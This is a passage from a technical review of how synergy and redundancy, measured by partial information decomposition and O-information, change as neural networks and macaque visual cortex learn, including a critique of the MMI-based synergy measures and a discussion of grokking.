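The researchers repeated the analysis with CIFAR10, a set of color photographs in ten categories. These networks had convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by two five-unit layers before the output. Over 10 runs, the networks classified 68.9% of new images correctly. C stayed level or rose slightly until about the tenth pass through the training data. It then dropped close to 1 and was again lower in the later layer.

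Copying the format of the output can't fully explain why C falls in the hidden layers. A one-hot output has a C of exactly 1, so Ehrlich and colleagues trained digit networks to give the answer as a four-digit binary number instead, a format with a C of 1.46. C in the hidden layers rose briefly after about ten passes and then fell below that of the output.

The result was less clear when the researchers assigned the digit labels at random, so that a network could only memorize them. The network reached about 30% accuracy on its training images. C rose to a pronounced peak around the 200th pass, just as training accuracy was rising, and then declined on the training images. It stayed much higher on test images, which also had random labels. Simplification therefore isn't uniform over training. Other researchers also describe synergy rising and falling in grokking, where a network starts to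 generalize long after it has memorized its training data.

Wider layers are harder to study. Sampling five units at random from a ten-unit layer showed a noisy decline in C, but this method can miss information that only larger groups hold, and it can count information as synergistic when a unit outside the sample provides it alone. Treating pairs of units as single larger units is more reliable because the true C must lie between the measured value and twice that value. C also declined under this method, but a wide layer would require merging so many units that the bounds would be too loose to be very informative.

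### Why a classifier has reason to simplify

A layer can't add information about the label that was missing from the layer before, but it can rearrange the information so that later layers can use it. The output layer can use only some arrangements. Each output unit computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activity, and the network chooses the class with the largest sum. A weighted sum can't compute XOR, so if the last hidden layer held the answer only as an XOR pattern, the network would get it wrong, and training would push the weights toward a different arrangement.

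This argument explains why XOR-like codes should disappear near the output, but not why C would fall all the way to 1. For example, the four-unit binary code has a C of 1.67, yet weighted sums can pick out all sixteen classes by giving each class positive weights for the units that should be on and negative weights for those that should be off. Something else must favor simpler codes, perhaps the network's spare capacity or the way gradient descent changes the weights.

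### A measure that doesn't keep falling

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition*, proposed another way to divide information by group size, which is easier to apply to large numbers of units. The information assigned to order k is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after observing a group of k − 1 units, minus the average that remains after observing k units. Ehrlich and colleagues averaged these orders to get a counterpart of C and applied it to their digit networks. This measure fell in the first few passes, then fluctuated at a fairly high level, and did not decline consistently from layer to layer.

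The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Reing and colleagues' measure averages over all groups of a given size, whereas C depends on the smallest group that works. If one unit holds a whole bit about the label and a second unit holds nothing, C is 1, since the first unit is enough. Reing and colleagues' measure is 1.5 even though there is no synergy, because a single unit provides only half a bit on average. For the one-hot code with four classes, their measure is 1.84. A network could therefore develop very simple codes and still have a high value on their measure.

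The comparison also shows that C depends on the choice of rule, which is a weakness. Under the MMI rule that Proca and colleagues use, the one-hot code has a C of 1.84 as well, because MMI uses the average information in each unit, and each unit of the code provides only 0.811 of the 2 bits on average. The shared-exclusions rule works outcome by outcome, so it counts the full 2 bits that the active unit provides. The fall toward 1 in networks was therefore found under one particular rule, and it needs support from measures that don't require such a choice.

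### Specialized units and duplicated information

In an earlier study, *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines on MNIST, each with 20 hidden units. These two-layer networks learn which combinations of image and label are likely, so they can generate examples as well as classify them. The researchers sampled pairs of hidden units at various stages of training and used I_min, the original redundancy rule, to decompose each pair's information about the digit.

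Tax and colleagues found two phases in training. Redundancy dominated at first, as the units all learned similar things about the digits, and later gave way to mostly unique information, which they interpret as specialization. About half of the units lost information about the digit midway through training, while the network as a whole kept improving. Two other redundancy measures gave qualitatively the same results.

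The late growth of unique information supports the idea that single units become informative on their own. But pairwise synergy also rose steadily throughout training, and the researchers suggest that the units that lost information may have come to rely more on synergy. In a separate comparison of trained networks with 20 to 500 hidden units, the larger networks made far fewer errors, but each of their units carried less information about the digit. The larger the groups of units the researchers examined, the larger the networks with the highest share of synergistic information. Results from five-unit layers may therefore overstate how concentrated information is in networks of realistic size.

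Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoided the choice of redundancy rule altogether. They use two averages that ordinary mutual information determines:

r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(all units; Y)

v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y | all other units) / I(all units; Y)

The degree of redundancy, r̄, is the number of single units that can provide a typical piece of information. The degree of vulnerability, v̄, is the number of units that are each needed to obtain it. Three copies of the answer have r̄ = 3 and v̄ = 0, a three-way XOR has r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 3, and a single informative unit among irrelevant ones has r̄ = v̄ = 1.

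C equals 1 whether one unit is informative or many units carry copies of the same information. Gutknecht and colleagues could tell these cases apart. In ten of the digit classifiers that Ehrlich and colleagues had trained, they found that r̄ generally rose during training and v̄ fell in every layer of every run, which means the label became available from a growing number of units separately. This shows that a move toward simpler access doesn't depend on the shared-exclusions rule, though it doesn't replicate the earlier result because the networks are the same.

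The fall in v̄ is stronger evidence against synergy than a rise in r̄, because redundancy can rise while synergy stays the same. Suppose two units hold one bit as an XOR and two others each copy a second bit. Then r̄ is 1, and adding a fifth unit that also copies the second bit raises it to 1.5 without changing the XOR. Vulnerability limits synergy more directly, because the full-order synergy that Proca and colleagues calculate is the smallest term in the sum for v̄. In a layer of M units, its share of the total therefore can't exceed v̄ / M. As v̄ approaches zero, full-order synergy about the label must also approach zero. Other kinds of synergy can remain, such as information that any two of three units provide but no single one does.

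Gutknecht and colleagues also suggest how their result could be consistent with the specialization that Tax and colleagues found. A layer might contain several groups of units, each redundantly encoding a different feature of the digits. Two units from different groups would then carry mostly unique information, even though the layer as a whole was highly redundant.

A network doesn't always use duplicated information. When the researchers switched off single units in the trained classifiers, removing those with higher vulnerability tended to cause more damage (a rank correlation of 0.72). But a network can also lose accuracy when it loses a unit whose information survives elsewhere, because its later weights are fixed and may not use the surviving copies.

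Gutknecht and colleagues also trained a larger network, an autoencoder with up to 2,048 units per layer, which compresses images of faces through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. The target was the input image. With 128 units in the narrow layer, redundancy rose rapidly during the first pass through the training data in every layer but the first, and vulnerability was practically zero throughout. The low vulnerability is unsurprising, because the analysis treats the 100,000 training images as the only possible inputs. Identifying an image therefore takes at most 16.6 bits, and each unit can hold up to 3, so almost any single unit in a layer of 2,048 will be dispensable. Comparing versions with 12 to 20 units in the narrow layer is more informative. The narrower ones ended with less redundancy and more vulnerability, as one would expect if duplication needs spare capacity.

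### Two other cases in which redundancy accompanies learning

The experiment on macaques in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* fits this pattern. Each of the two animals learned two tasks over several weeks: to distinguish orientations of 0° and 90°, and to distinguish the diagonals at 45° and 135°. The researchers recorded from V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, through implants with 96 electrodes. They compared the neurons' actual Fisher information about the orientation with its value after shuffling the trials separately for each neuron:

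redundancy = I(shuffled) − I(real)

Shuffling removes the correlations between neurons but keeps each neuron's own responses, so the shuffled value is the sum of the information each neuron carries individually. Like r̄, this measure compares that sum with the information the neurons carry together, so it can't distinguish a gain in redundancy from a loss of synergy.

Redundancy rose in all four combinations of animal and task, and the redundant share of the information per neuron grew from about zero to 50%. The population's real information didn't fall, and it grew with learning in three of the four cases, but the information in individual neurons grew faster. A downstream area that received input from only a few neurons would therefore have gotten more information from them than before.

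When the same animals looked at the stimuli without a task, redundancy didn't rise consistently. The researchers think this supports their feedback explanation over lasting changes in the wiring from the eye. If feedback spreads the animal's belief about the orientation, redundancy should also build up as that belief forms during a trial. Late in learning, it did in three of the four cases, and in the fourth it increased only early in the trial. The classifiers of Ehrlich and colleagues have no feedback connections, so if both systems make single units more informative, they do so in different ways.

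Hopfield networks, which store patterns across interconnected units and can recover a pattern from a damaged copy, are a looser parallel. Their capacity is about 0.14 patterns per unit under the classical learning rule. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (Blümel, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) decomposed the information that two sources provide about a unit's output. The sources were the input from the rest of the network and the value that the stored pattern requires. Redundancy was high while the network was within its capacity and collapsed when the network was overloaded.

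They then trained each unit to maximize this redundancy. Capacity rose to 1.59, so a network of 100 units could store about 159 patterns, compared with 14 under the classical rule. A search over weighted combinations of the PID terms raised capacity to 1.7, still below the theoretical limit of 2.

The large improvement isn't evidence that units should duplicate one another. Redundancy here means that the rest of the network drives a unit toward the value it should have, which is close to a definition of successful recall. Maximizing the mutual information between a unit's output and the required value, a goal that needs no decomposition, did just as well, with a capacity of 1.62. Blümel and colleagues reply that this goal works by implicitly raising redundancy. Networks trained to maximize redundancy minus synergy stored no patterns, so even in this setting one can't simply treat redundancy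 as good and synergy as bad.

### Different sources and different targets

These studies use the same vocabulary for quite different relationships:

| Study | Sources | Target | Change with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proca and colleagues | Pairs of inputs or units | The next layer, or the same layer's next state | Larger synergistic share when tasks bring new inputs to combine |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | All units in a layer | Class label | C falls toward 1 |
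| Tax and colleagues | Pairs of hidden units | Class label | Redundancy dominates first, unique information later; the amount of synergy rises |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | All units in a layer | Class label or input image | More redundancy; less vulnerability in the classifiers |
| *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* | Recorded neurons | Orientation of the stimulus | More redundancy |
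| Blümel and colleagues | Input from the network and the required value | The unit's own output | High redundancy while recall works |

The rise in synergy that Proca and colleagues found is compatible with the fall in C that Ehrlich and colleagues found, because the two studies use different targets. When the target is the next layer, any step that combines units can register as synergy, even plain addition, as in the earlier example of two Gaussian sources. A classifier's output units compute such sums from the last hidden layer, so that layer can have a C near 1 when the target is the label and, at the same time, a large synergistic share when the target is the output units.

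One result may help produce the other, because a network that combines more in its early layers can have simpler codes in its late ones. This fits the decline in C from layer to layer.

The difference in tasks does less to resolve the disagreement. The classifiers also had to integrate information, since no single pixel identifies a digit, but they had no second task that placed different demands on the same units. Proca and colleagues' idea that networks share units between tasks concerns how a network represents the correct answer. It predicts that C about the answer will be higher in networks trained to judge different input blocks, as in NeuroGym, than in networks that always judge the same block. If simplification is the general rule, C should end up near 1 in the last hidden layer in both cases. The results from the digit and photograph classifiers don't test these predictions because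 each classifier learned a single task, and the synergy figures from Animal-AI and NeuroGym don't test them because they don't measure information about the answer.

A difference in targets also doesn't explain why Tax and colleagues saw synergy about the label increase, because they used the same target as Ehrlich and colleagues. However, they measured pairs of units, used a different redundancy rule and studied networks that also model the images. They also describe an increase in the amount of synergy, whereas C depends on synergy's share of the total information, which was growing at the same time.

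The two sides largely agree on the role of capacity. Ehrlich and colleagues expect a layer to need more synergistic codes as it approaches the limit of what it can hold, and Proca and colleagues suggest something similar about their ten-neuron layers. The digit classifiers were far from that limit, with 3.32 bits of label information in layers that could hold 15 bits. Experiments with wider layers would test the idea, but pairwise measurements could mislead, because synergy shifted toward bigger groups of units in the larger restricted Boltzmann machines.

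## The view that the measured growth comes from the measure

Proca and colleagues measured synergy by choosing a redundancy rule and an estimator, averaging over pairs of units, and dividing by the total information. Each of these steps has known limits. Some of the researchers who published those limits, including Fernando Rosas and Pedro Mediano, also worked on the Animal-AI and NeuroGym experiments. None of the published criticism is directed at those experiments, so the case against the measured growth has to be built from more general results.

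### Separate information that counts as synergy

Under MMI, a pair's synergy is its joint information minus whatever the stronger unit carries alone. Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller remainder, so the formula can also be written as

S = min{ I(X₁; Y | X₂), I(X₂; Y | X₁) }

where I(X₁; Y | X₂) is what the first unit adds for someone who already knows the second. Synergy is therefore positive whenever each unit adds something to the other, even if the two never interact.

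The standard example is the two-bit copy. Two units hold independent random bits, and the next layer copies each bit into its own unit. The next layer's state contains 2 bits, and each of the original units alone provides 1 of them. Under MMI, this counts as 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, so the synergistic share is 50%, even though neither original unit has any information about the other's bit and the network never combines the two.

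I_min gives the same figures, because each unit provides exactly 1 bit about each of the four possible outcomes. As one of the main checks in the original experiments, Proca and colleagues repeated their logic-gate and Animal-AI analyses with I_min and found the same pattern, with slightly lower synergy. This check is weaker than it appears because the two rules share a flaw, which can produce the same error in both sets of results. In the review by Liardi and colleagues, both rules fail a requirement called independent identity, under which independent sources have no redundancy in the two-bit copy. Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to choose a second rule from a different family, so that it can give a different result from the first.

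Harder and colleagues proposed one such rule in 2013, objecting that I_min compares amounts of information and not their content. Bertschinger and colleagues proposed another, BROJA, in 2014. It considers every joint distribution that preserves each source's relationship with the target, and finds the one in which the pair is least informative about the target. Synergy is the information the real pair carries beyond that minimum. In the two-bit copy, the target determines both sources, so no other joint distribution is possible and the synergy is zero. Both rules give each unit 1 bit of unique information here.

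The choice of rule strongly affects how well the synergistic share distinguishes combining inputs from only transmitting them. The table shows this share for different operations that the next layer could perform on two independent random bits. The last column gives S − R as a share of the total, which is the same under every rule.

| What the next layer holds | MMI and I_min | BROJA | (S − R) / total |
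|---|---|---|---|
| One bit only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both bits, in separate units | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| The sum of the bits | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| The XOR of the bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under MMI, the synergy share is higher when a layer adds two bits together than when it ignores one of them, but passing both along unchanged produces most of that increase. If two independent units provide a and b bits that the next layer keeps separate, the synergy share is the smaller amount divided by a + b. It rises gradually from zero to 50% as the weaker unit comes to provide as much information as the stronger one.

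Suppose a network has to carry two modalities. It has four independent input numbers, two in each block, and the next layer stores the ones the network uses in separate units. If the network uses only the first block, one pair of inputs has a share of 50% and the other five pairs have none, so the average is 8%. If it uses both blocks, all six pairs have a share of 50%. Measured synergy has grown sixfold even though the network has not combined any two numbers.

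This toy model reproduces the main NeuroGym pattern. Incongruent task pairs score higher because they need both blocks, while congruent pairs need only one. When sequential training makes a network forget its first task, the network also stops carrying that task's block, which lowers the score for incongruent pairs but not for congruent pairs. In Animal-AI, an agent that separately passes on information about two barriers would have an average share of 17% over the three pairs of raycasts, and one that does so for all three barriers would have 50%. Agents in the three-barrier task did have to combine information about the barriers somewhere to choose a good move, but the measure would have risen even if they had only started to pass on information about the third barrier.

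Real layers don't store their inputs this neatly, but the two-bit copy is less exotic than it looks. As Ehrlich and colleagues noted of image classifiers, different inputs almost never produce the same state in a layer. If the next layer's state reveals the states of both source units, each unit's information about it equals that unit's own entropy, and the MMI synergy becomes

S = min{ H(X₁ | X₂), H(X₂ | X₁) }

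This depends on how variable and how independent the two units are, but not on what the next layer does with them. BROJA synergy would be zero. Coarse bins and inactive neurons discard some information, and in NeuroGym the ten hidden neurons receive more than ten numbers, so the experiments fall short of this limit by an unknown amount. Riedl and Rosas also warn that differences in the sources' entropy can be mistaken for differences in synergy.

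There is a serious argument that independent sources can be redundant. The four outcomes of a two-bit copy could just as well be labeled A, B, C and D, and nothing in the probabilities would then show that the target has two parts. The two sources also have something in common. When both bits are 0, for example, each separately rules out D, the outcome where both are 1. The rule that Ehrlich and colleagues use is built on such shared exclusions. Under this rule synergy also has a share of 21% here, which is why their code with two binary digits has a representational complexity of 1.21. Liardi and colleagues trace much of the dispute over redundancy rules to whether the decomposition may depend on how the target is built or only on its statistics.

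The stronger interpretation of the experiments is still unsupported even if one accepts the defense. If the 1 bit of synergy in a two-bit copy is legitimate, synergy is not evidence that a network combines its inputs.

Proca and colleagues acknowledge that MMI and I_min have no meaningful operational interpretation. They chose these measures because earlier brain studies had used them and because both are easy to compute with many sources. The ease of computing them with many sources matters little for the main results, which concern two sources at a time. BROJA is defined for two sources, and Venkatesh and Schamberg have proposed a related rule for multidimensional Gaussian variables that also passes the two-bit test.

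A reanalysis wouldn't need a new rule. It could use S − R, which requires only the three mutual informations that the researchers already had to estimate for each pair, and which is zero when the next layer merely keeps two independent sources apart. Any pair with an MMI share above 50% would also count in the researchers' favor, because its joint information must exceed the sum of what the two units provide alone, which makes synergy greater than redundancy under every rule.

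### A share that rises with the total

The division by total information brings its own problem. Under MMI, the synergistic share of a pair is

S / I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 − max{ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) } / I(X₁, X₂; Y)

so it rises whenever the better unit accounts for less of what the pair provides. Suppose two units duplicate one bit and the next layer copies it. Their synergistic share is zero. If one unit switches to a different, independent bit and the next layer keeps both, the share becomes 50%. One could call this a rise in synergy, but it is more natural to say that the units have stopped duplicating each other.

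The synergistic share also changes with the amount of noise, even when the sources' weights and the correlation between them stay the same. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, using a target that is the average of two correlated Gaussian sources plus noise. With a noise variance of 1, the two sources together carry 2 bits about the target, and 56% of that information is synergistic. With a noise variance of 100, they carry 0.1 bits, of which 26% is synergistic and most is redundant.

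As noise falls, synergy makes up a growing share of the total information. The two sources together can determine the target more and more precisely, and for continuous variables their joint information grows without limit. The information from one source alone levels off because the other's contribution remains unknown, so any joint information beyond that level counts as synergy.

Liardi and colleagues found the same tendency in random systems. They generated 10,000 Gaussian systems with a total of 1 nat (1.44 bits) and another 10,000 with 3 nats. Unique information dominated most of the systems with 1 nat, while synergy clearly dominated those with 3 nats.

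The networks in Animal-AI and NeuroGym were tested without added noise. But when only two of a layer's ten neurons are measured, the other eight have the same effect as noise, because they influence the next layer in ways that can't be predicted from the pair. When training gives a pair more influence over the next layer, the pair's total information rises, and its synergistic share tends to rise too. Networks that have to use more inputs may well pass on more information in total. The main text by Proca and colleagues reports only shares, so readers can't tell from it how much of the increase would remain among pairs with equal totals.

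### Estimators and bins

The NeuroGym figures come from a Gaussian copula estimator, which uses only correlations. In a pure XOR relationship, every pairwise correlation is zero, so the estimator reports zero information even though the true synergy is 1 bit.

This error makes synergy look smaller, so it can't by itself explain the high measured values, but it limits what we can conclude from them. The copula would miss the synergy in the earlier example of a shared neuron that signals "left" in one task and "right" in the other, because that relationship is an XOR. It can detect synergy from sums, such as the 0.29 bits in the earlier example of a unit that adds two Gaussian sources. The NeuroGym result is therefore evidence that the networks added more signals together or kept more signals apart, but little evidence that their neurons changed meaning between tasks.

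Underestimation can also produce a false trend. If training replaced XOR-like relationships with additive ones, the estimate would rise while the true synergy stayed the same or fell.

Binning has the opposite bias. The other two experiments used plug-in estimates, which insert the binned frequencies directly into the formulas. With limited data, chance coincidences look like information, and Riedl and Rosas note that plug-in estimates of mutual information are too high and inflate synergy. In a standard approximation, the excess is proportional to (source states − 1) × (target states − 1). With three bins, one neuron has 3 states and a pair has 9, so the excess is four times as large for the pair, and three quarters of the spurious information is counted as synergy. With ten bins, the fraction rises to 91%. Two neurons unrelated to the target could therefore appear to have a synergistic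 share of 75% or more.

The comparison used the same bins and test arrangements before and after training, which removes some of this bias. But a network that visits more distinct states after training will still have a larger excess.

The four alternative binning schemes that Proca and colleagues tried, in which every bin held an equal number of samples, gave qualitatively similar results. They also varied several other choices, but no check covered all the experiments:

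| Check | Logic gates | Animal-AI | NeuroGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min as well as MMI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alternative bins | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Estimator | Bins only | Bins only | Gaussian copula only |
| Twenty neurons per layer | Yes | No | No |
| Full-order synergy as well as pairwise | Yes | No | No |

The researchers describe their findings as consistent across two estimators. The overall pattern is consistent, but they never applied both estimators to the same networks. They considered the copula incompatible with the discrete inputs in the logic-gate and Animal-AI tasks. For NeuroGym they used only MMI because it is very similar to I_min for Gaussian variables, and in some cases identical. However, Barrett's proof doesn't cover NeuroGym, because the target there was the state of ten neurons.

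These checks make it unlikely that one unlucky choice of bins produced the Animal-AI result. They protect much less against biases that all the bin schemes share. Riedl and Rosas recommend correcting the estimate and comparing it with shuffled data, in which any remaining synergy must be spurious. Proca and colleagues describe neither step.

### What pairs leave out

The synergy of a pair of neurons is weak evidence about the layer as a whole. Ehrlich and colleagues described sampling errors in both directions, so a value computed from a few sampled neurons can be higher or lower than the layer's complexity.

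Pairwise synergy does not detect a neuron that provides the answer alone, which is a problem when comparing the growth of synergy with the fall in representational complexity. In the earlier example of three units, where the target is the XOR of the first two and the third is irrelevant, the pairwise average is a third of a bit. Now suppose the third unit learns to hold the XOR itself. The representation is simpler because a single unit now provides the answer, but the average is still a third of a bit because the first two units remain a synergistic pair.

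Full-order synergy can detect it, but not in this layer, where the irrelevant unit already keeps full-order synergy at zero. If the layer had started with only its two informative units, full-order synergy would have been one bit and would have dropped to zero when the third unit was added. This sensitivity to irrelevant units is also a weakness. Proca and colleagues preferred pairs partly because synergy and redundancy were both more prevalent at that scale. Measuring pairs is a reasonable way to detect synergy somewhere in a layer, but it can't establish that the layer's information has become harder to access.

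### Random systems are already synergistic

A claim that synergy grows also needs a baseline, and the baseline shouldn't be zero, because synergy already dominates in most randomly chosen Gaussian systems. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) measured the balance between synergy and redundancy in random systems using the O-information, which is negative when synergy dominates. Synergy dominated in about 63% of all possible correlation patterns for three Gaussian variables. With eight variables, they had to draw more than a thousand random systems to find one that synergy didn't dominate.

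They proved that the average O-information falls without limit as variables are added, for both binary and Gaussian variables. For binary systems drawn uniformly from all possible distributions, each additional variable eventually lowers the average by about 0.28 bits. The Gaussian average falls faster. Their formula gives about −10 bits for ten variables and −31 bits for twenty, so this doubling roughly triples the excess of synergy over redundancy.

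This makes it easy to misread comparisons between networks of different sizes. A layer of twenty neurons would be expected to have a more negative O-information than a layer of ten even if both were random. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing each system with random systems of the same size. Pairwise synergy needs a different correction, since it can shrink as layers widen. In a unit that adds up ten independent Gaussian sources of equal strength, each pair of sources has 0.085 bits of synergy. With twenty sources, each pair has 0.039 bits, because the unit still adds its inputs but each pair contributes a smaller share of the sum.

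An untrained network may already have substantial synergy, so a trained network's high synergy may owe little to learning. But an untrained network isn't a random draw from all possible systems, because its neurons compute weighted sums of the same inputs, which tends to make them correlated and redundant. The only way to know how much synergy a particular network starts with is to measure an untrained version with the same architecture, inputs and number of samples. *Statistical Dark Matter* leaves open whether real complex systems lean toward synergy as strongly as random ones do, and mentions that evolution may favor redundancy because it protects against errors.

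It also shows that if several independent variables feed into one variable, the O-information of the whole group is never positive, whether the function connecting them is an XOR, a sum, something partly random or anything else. In Animal-AI, the barriers are close to independent by design because the test includes every arrangement of them, so some synergy is built into the test.

Size doesn't explain the differences that Proca and colleagues found. The layers they compared all had ten neurons, and in Animal-AI they measured the same agents twice with the same test. The objection is stronger against claims about large models, where the number of components varies and researchers often use an untrained model as the control.

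*Statistical Dark Matter* also contains a result that favors the opposite view. The researchers generated data with interactions among three or more variables and fitted models that allow only pairwise interactions. The fitted models reproduced the averages and covariances to within about 1% but lost much of the synergy, and they lost more in larger systems. One of these models was the multivariate Gaussian, which is close to what the copula assumes. Networks may therefore contain more synergy than the NeuroGym analysis could detect. MMI can still overstate the synergy of a pair while the estimator misses synergy of a different kind.

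### Null models as a remedy

Liardi and colleagues proposed null models in 2025 to deal with the dependence on total information. A null model is a random system that matches the real one in some chosen respect and shows what to expect from that respect alone. Here it has to match the total information. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the real system's total information and decompose it.
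2. Generate a random system of the same type, and adjust its noise until it has the same total.
3. Decompose the random system, and repeat this many times.
4. Report where the real system's synergy ranks among the random ones.

A rank of 0.9 means the system has more synergy than 90% of random systems with equally informative sources. In the example with two correlated Gaussian sources, this rank stayed nearly constant as the noise increased, while the ordinary share fell.

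The correction can change a study's conclusion. The researchers applied it to magnetic recordings of brain activity from people who had taken LSD (15 people), ketamine (19) or psilocybin (14), and compared each drug with a placebo. They repeatedly picked ten brain regions, divided them into two groups of five, and decomposed the information that the groups' past carried about their joint future. The drugs reduced both the total information and the amount of synergy, while synergy's share of the total showed no consistent change across the three drugs. When measured relative to null models, however, synergy was higher than under placebo for all three drugs, and redundancy was lower.

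The null models also brought the results of different redundancy rules closer together. Under psilocybin, the correlation between the synergy changes measured with MMI and those measured with another rule, common change in surprisal, rose from −0.44 with ordinary shares to 0.79 with the null models. In a pooled analysis of all three drugs, the correlation rose only from −0.10 to 0.11. In a supplement, Liardi and colleagues report that agreement between MMI and a third rule declined slightly in one comparison.

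The method would suit both experiments, since NeuroGym already uses a Gaussian estimator and a version for discrete data could be used for Animal-AI. *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality* applies the idea to recorded neurons. It compares each real pair with simulated pairs that switch on and off at random, with enough independent noise to match the real pair's total information. If incongruent tasks still produced more synergy than congruent ones after such a correction, a difference in total information could not explain it.

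The result would depend on which random systems one chose. Liardi and colleagues caution that null models must resemble the real system in some meaningful way. For the brain recordings, they therefore repeated the analysis with random systems built from coefficients fitted to the real data, and got consistent results. A similar test for NeuroGym could mix weights from networks trained on congruent and incongruent tasks, then rescale them to match each total. The ranks can also jump when a component is close to zero, so Liardi and colleagues suggest examining such cases without normalization.

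Comparing a network with a null model does not change the redundancy rule. If MMI counts separately stored information as synergy in the real network, it also does so in the random ones, and a network that keeps its inputs unusually well separated could still rank high. A study can rule this out by using BROJA or another rule that passes the two-bit test, or by simply measuring S − R.

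## Does synergy rise steadily during training, or rise and then fall?

Proca and colleagues measured synergy only at the end of each stage of training, so their results don't show how it changed within each stage. Ehrlich and colleagues tracked their classifiers throughout training and found that representational complexity mostly fell. Both findings could hold if networks first combine their inputs and then simplify the result. A phenomenon called grokking is a good place to check this because learning is spread over a long time.

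### Grokking

A network that groks fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones until much later in training. The usual example is modular addition, where the network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. For 60 and 50, the answer is 13. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs and can memorize those, but it has to learn the rule to answer the rest.

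This task is as synergistic as a task can be. If the second number is equally likely to take any value, knowing the first leaves all 97 answers equally likely. Together the two numbers determine the answer, which carries 6.6 bits of information. Under any redundancy rule that avoids negative terms, all 6.6 bits are therefore synergy between the inputs. This doesn't determine how the network's units represent the answer.

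### Five phases in a small network

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on 40% of these equations, using five random starting points for each setting. To make the analysis manageable, they grouped neurons with similar activity into ten clusters and calculated the O-information for every combination of two or more clusters. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. The two values usually come from different combinations, so synergy and redundancy can rise or fall together. A single O-information value for the whole layer couldn't show this.

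With a low weight decay of 0.1, they found five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | Neurons pick up basic patterns separately |
| Emergence | Rises quickly | Falls | The network begins to combine features |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | The network overfits |
| Delayed emergence | Rises quickly | Rises | The features now combine into a general solution |
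| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | The network drops interactions it doesn't need |

The most synergistic combination of clusters grew in both emergence phases and shrank during divergence, so synergy rose and fell twice. Accuracy on new equations rose in the last phase, while synergy was falling for the second time.

The interpretations go further than the measurements. The O-information doesn't include a target variable, so it can't show whether the synergy was about the answer. Clustering similar neurons also hides redundancy within each cluster, which makes changes in redundancy hard to judge. Clauw and colleagues didn't measure compression directly, so "decoupling" is a plausible explanation for the fall in synergy, but the fall could have other causes.

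### Weight decay, starting weights and the early peak

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each update. When Clauw and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 2, the networks generalized sooner after memorizing. The first rise in synergy was larger and was followed directly by decoupling, with no divergence or second rise. With weight decay at 10 or 50, synergy was lower and the networks never grokked.

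Large initial weights had a similar effect to moderate weight decay. The researchers multiplied the initial weights by 8, kept their overall size constant during training, and turned weight decay off. These networks also went directly into an emergence phase, though redundancy dropped first and synergy rose only later. When the multiplier was 1 or much larger (50 in the paper's figures, but 5 in its text), synergy dropped quickly and never recovered.

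Clauw and colleagues suggest that a small early peak in synergy predicts whether a network will grok, because all three settings that grokked had such a peak and the other four didn't. They acknowledge that the claim needs checking with more models and statistical tests.

The failures at high weight decay are also poor test cases. In the usual implementation of the training method used for these networks, each update multiplies every weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the weight decay. At the learning rate used, 0.03, a decay of 10 removes 30% of every weight at each step, and a decay of 50 gives a factor of −0.5, which reverses the sign of every weight. Such networks may struggle to learn anything, whereas a useful predictor has the harder task of distinguishing networks that memorize and later generalize from networks that only memorize.

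A better comparison could vary the amount of training data slightly. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), networks learning the same addition task didn't fully grok with 40% of the equations but clearly did with 45%. If the early peak appeared only in the networks trained on 45%, it would be a much more convincing warning sign. Clauw and colleagues got grokking with 40%, so the threshold depends on the network and training method.

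To test whether the synergistic neurons cause generalization, they also extracted the most synergistic subnetwork, set all the other neurons to zero, and trained it alone. With a weight decay of 2, it grokked in fewer passes through the data than the full network. With a weight decay of 0.1, it reached similar accuracy but improved less suddenly. However, in the networks that went straight into an emergence phase, the subnetwork didn't differ much from the remaining neurons, so the evidence that it has a special role is weak. Lesioning these neurons in the finished network would more directly test what they contribute to it, since training them alone tests what they can learn.

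### A tensor network that moves the other way

In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) reported a change in the opposite direction. They used tensor networks, a technique from quantum physics that represents a very large table of numbers as a chain of small tables. One model sorted tiny images of clothing into dresses, sneakers and bags. Another sorted satellite measurements of farmland into vineyards, olive groves and cropland.

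For the clothing images, the O-information was strongly negative at first, which means synergy dominated. Around the eighth or ninth epoch, the O-information jumped to a positive peak and then settled, as accuracy improved. For the satellite data, the O-information rose around the 46th epoch but stayed negative, and the model did badly on new data. Pomarico and colleagues conclude that redundancy accompanies successful learning and that lasting synergy is typical of an overfitted or random classifier.

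The shift is indeed toward redundancy rather than synergy, but this study measured the three scores that the model gives to the three classes, while Clauw and colleagues measured hidden neurons. Redundancy among such scores isn't a general sign of success. If a perfect classifier gives the right class a 1 and the others a 0, and all three classes are equally common, each score has an entropy of 0.918 bits, and any two scores have the same entropy as all three, 1.585 bits. The O-information is then 1.585 + 3 × (0.918 − 1.585) = −0.415 bits, which is negative, so synergy dominates.

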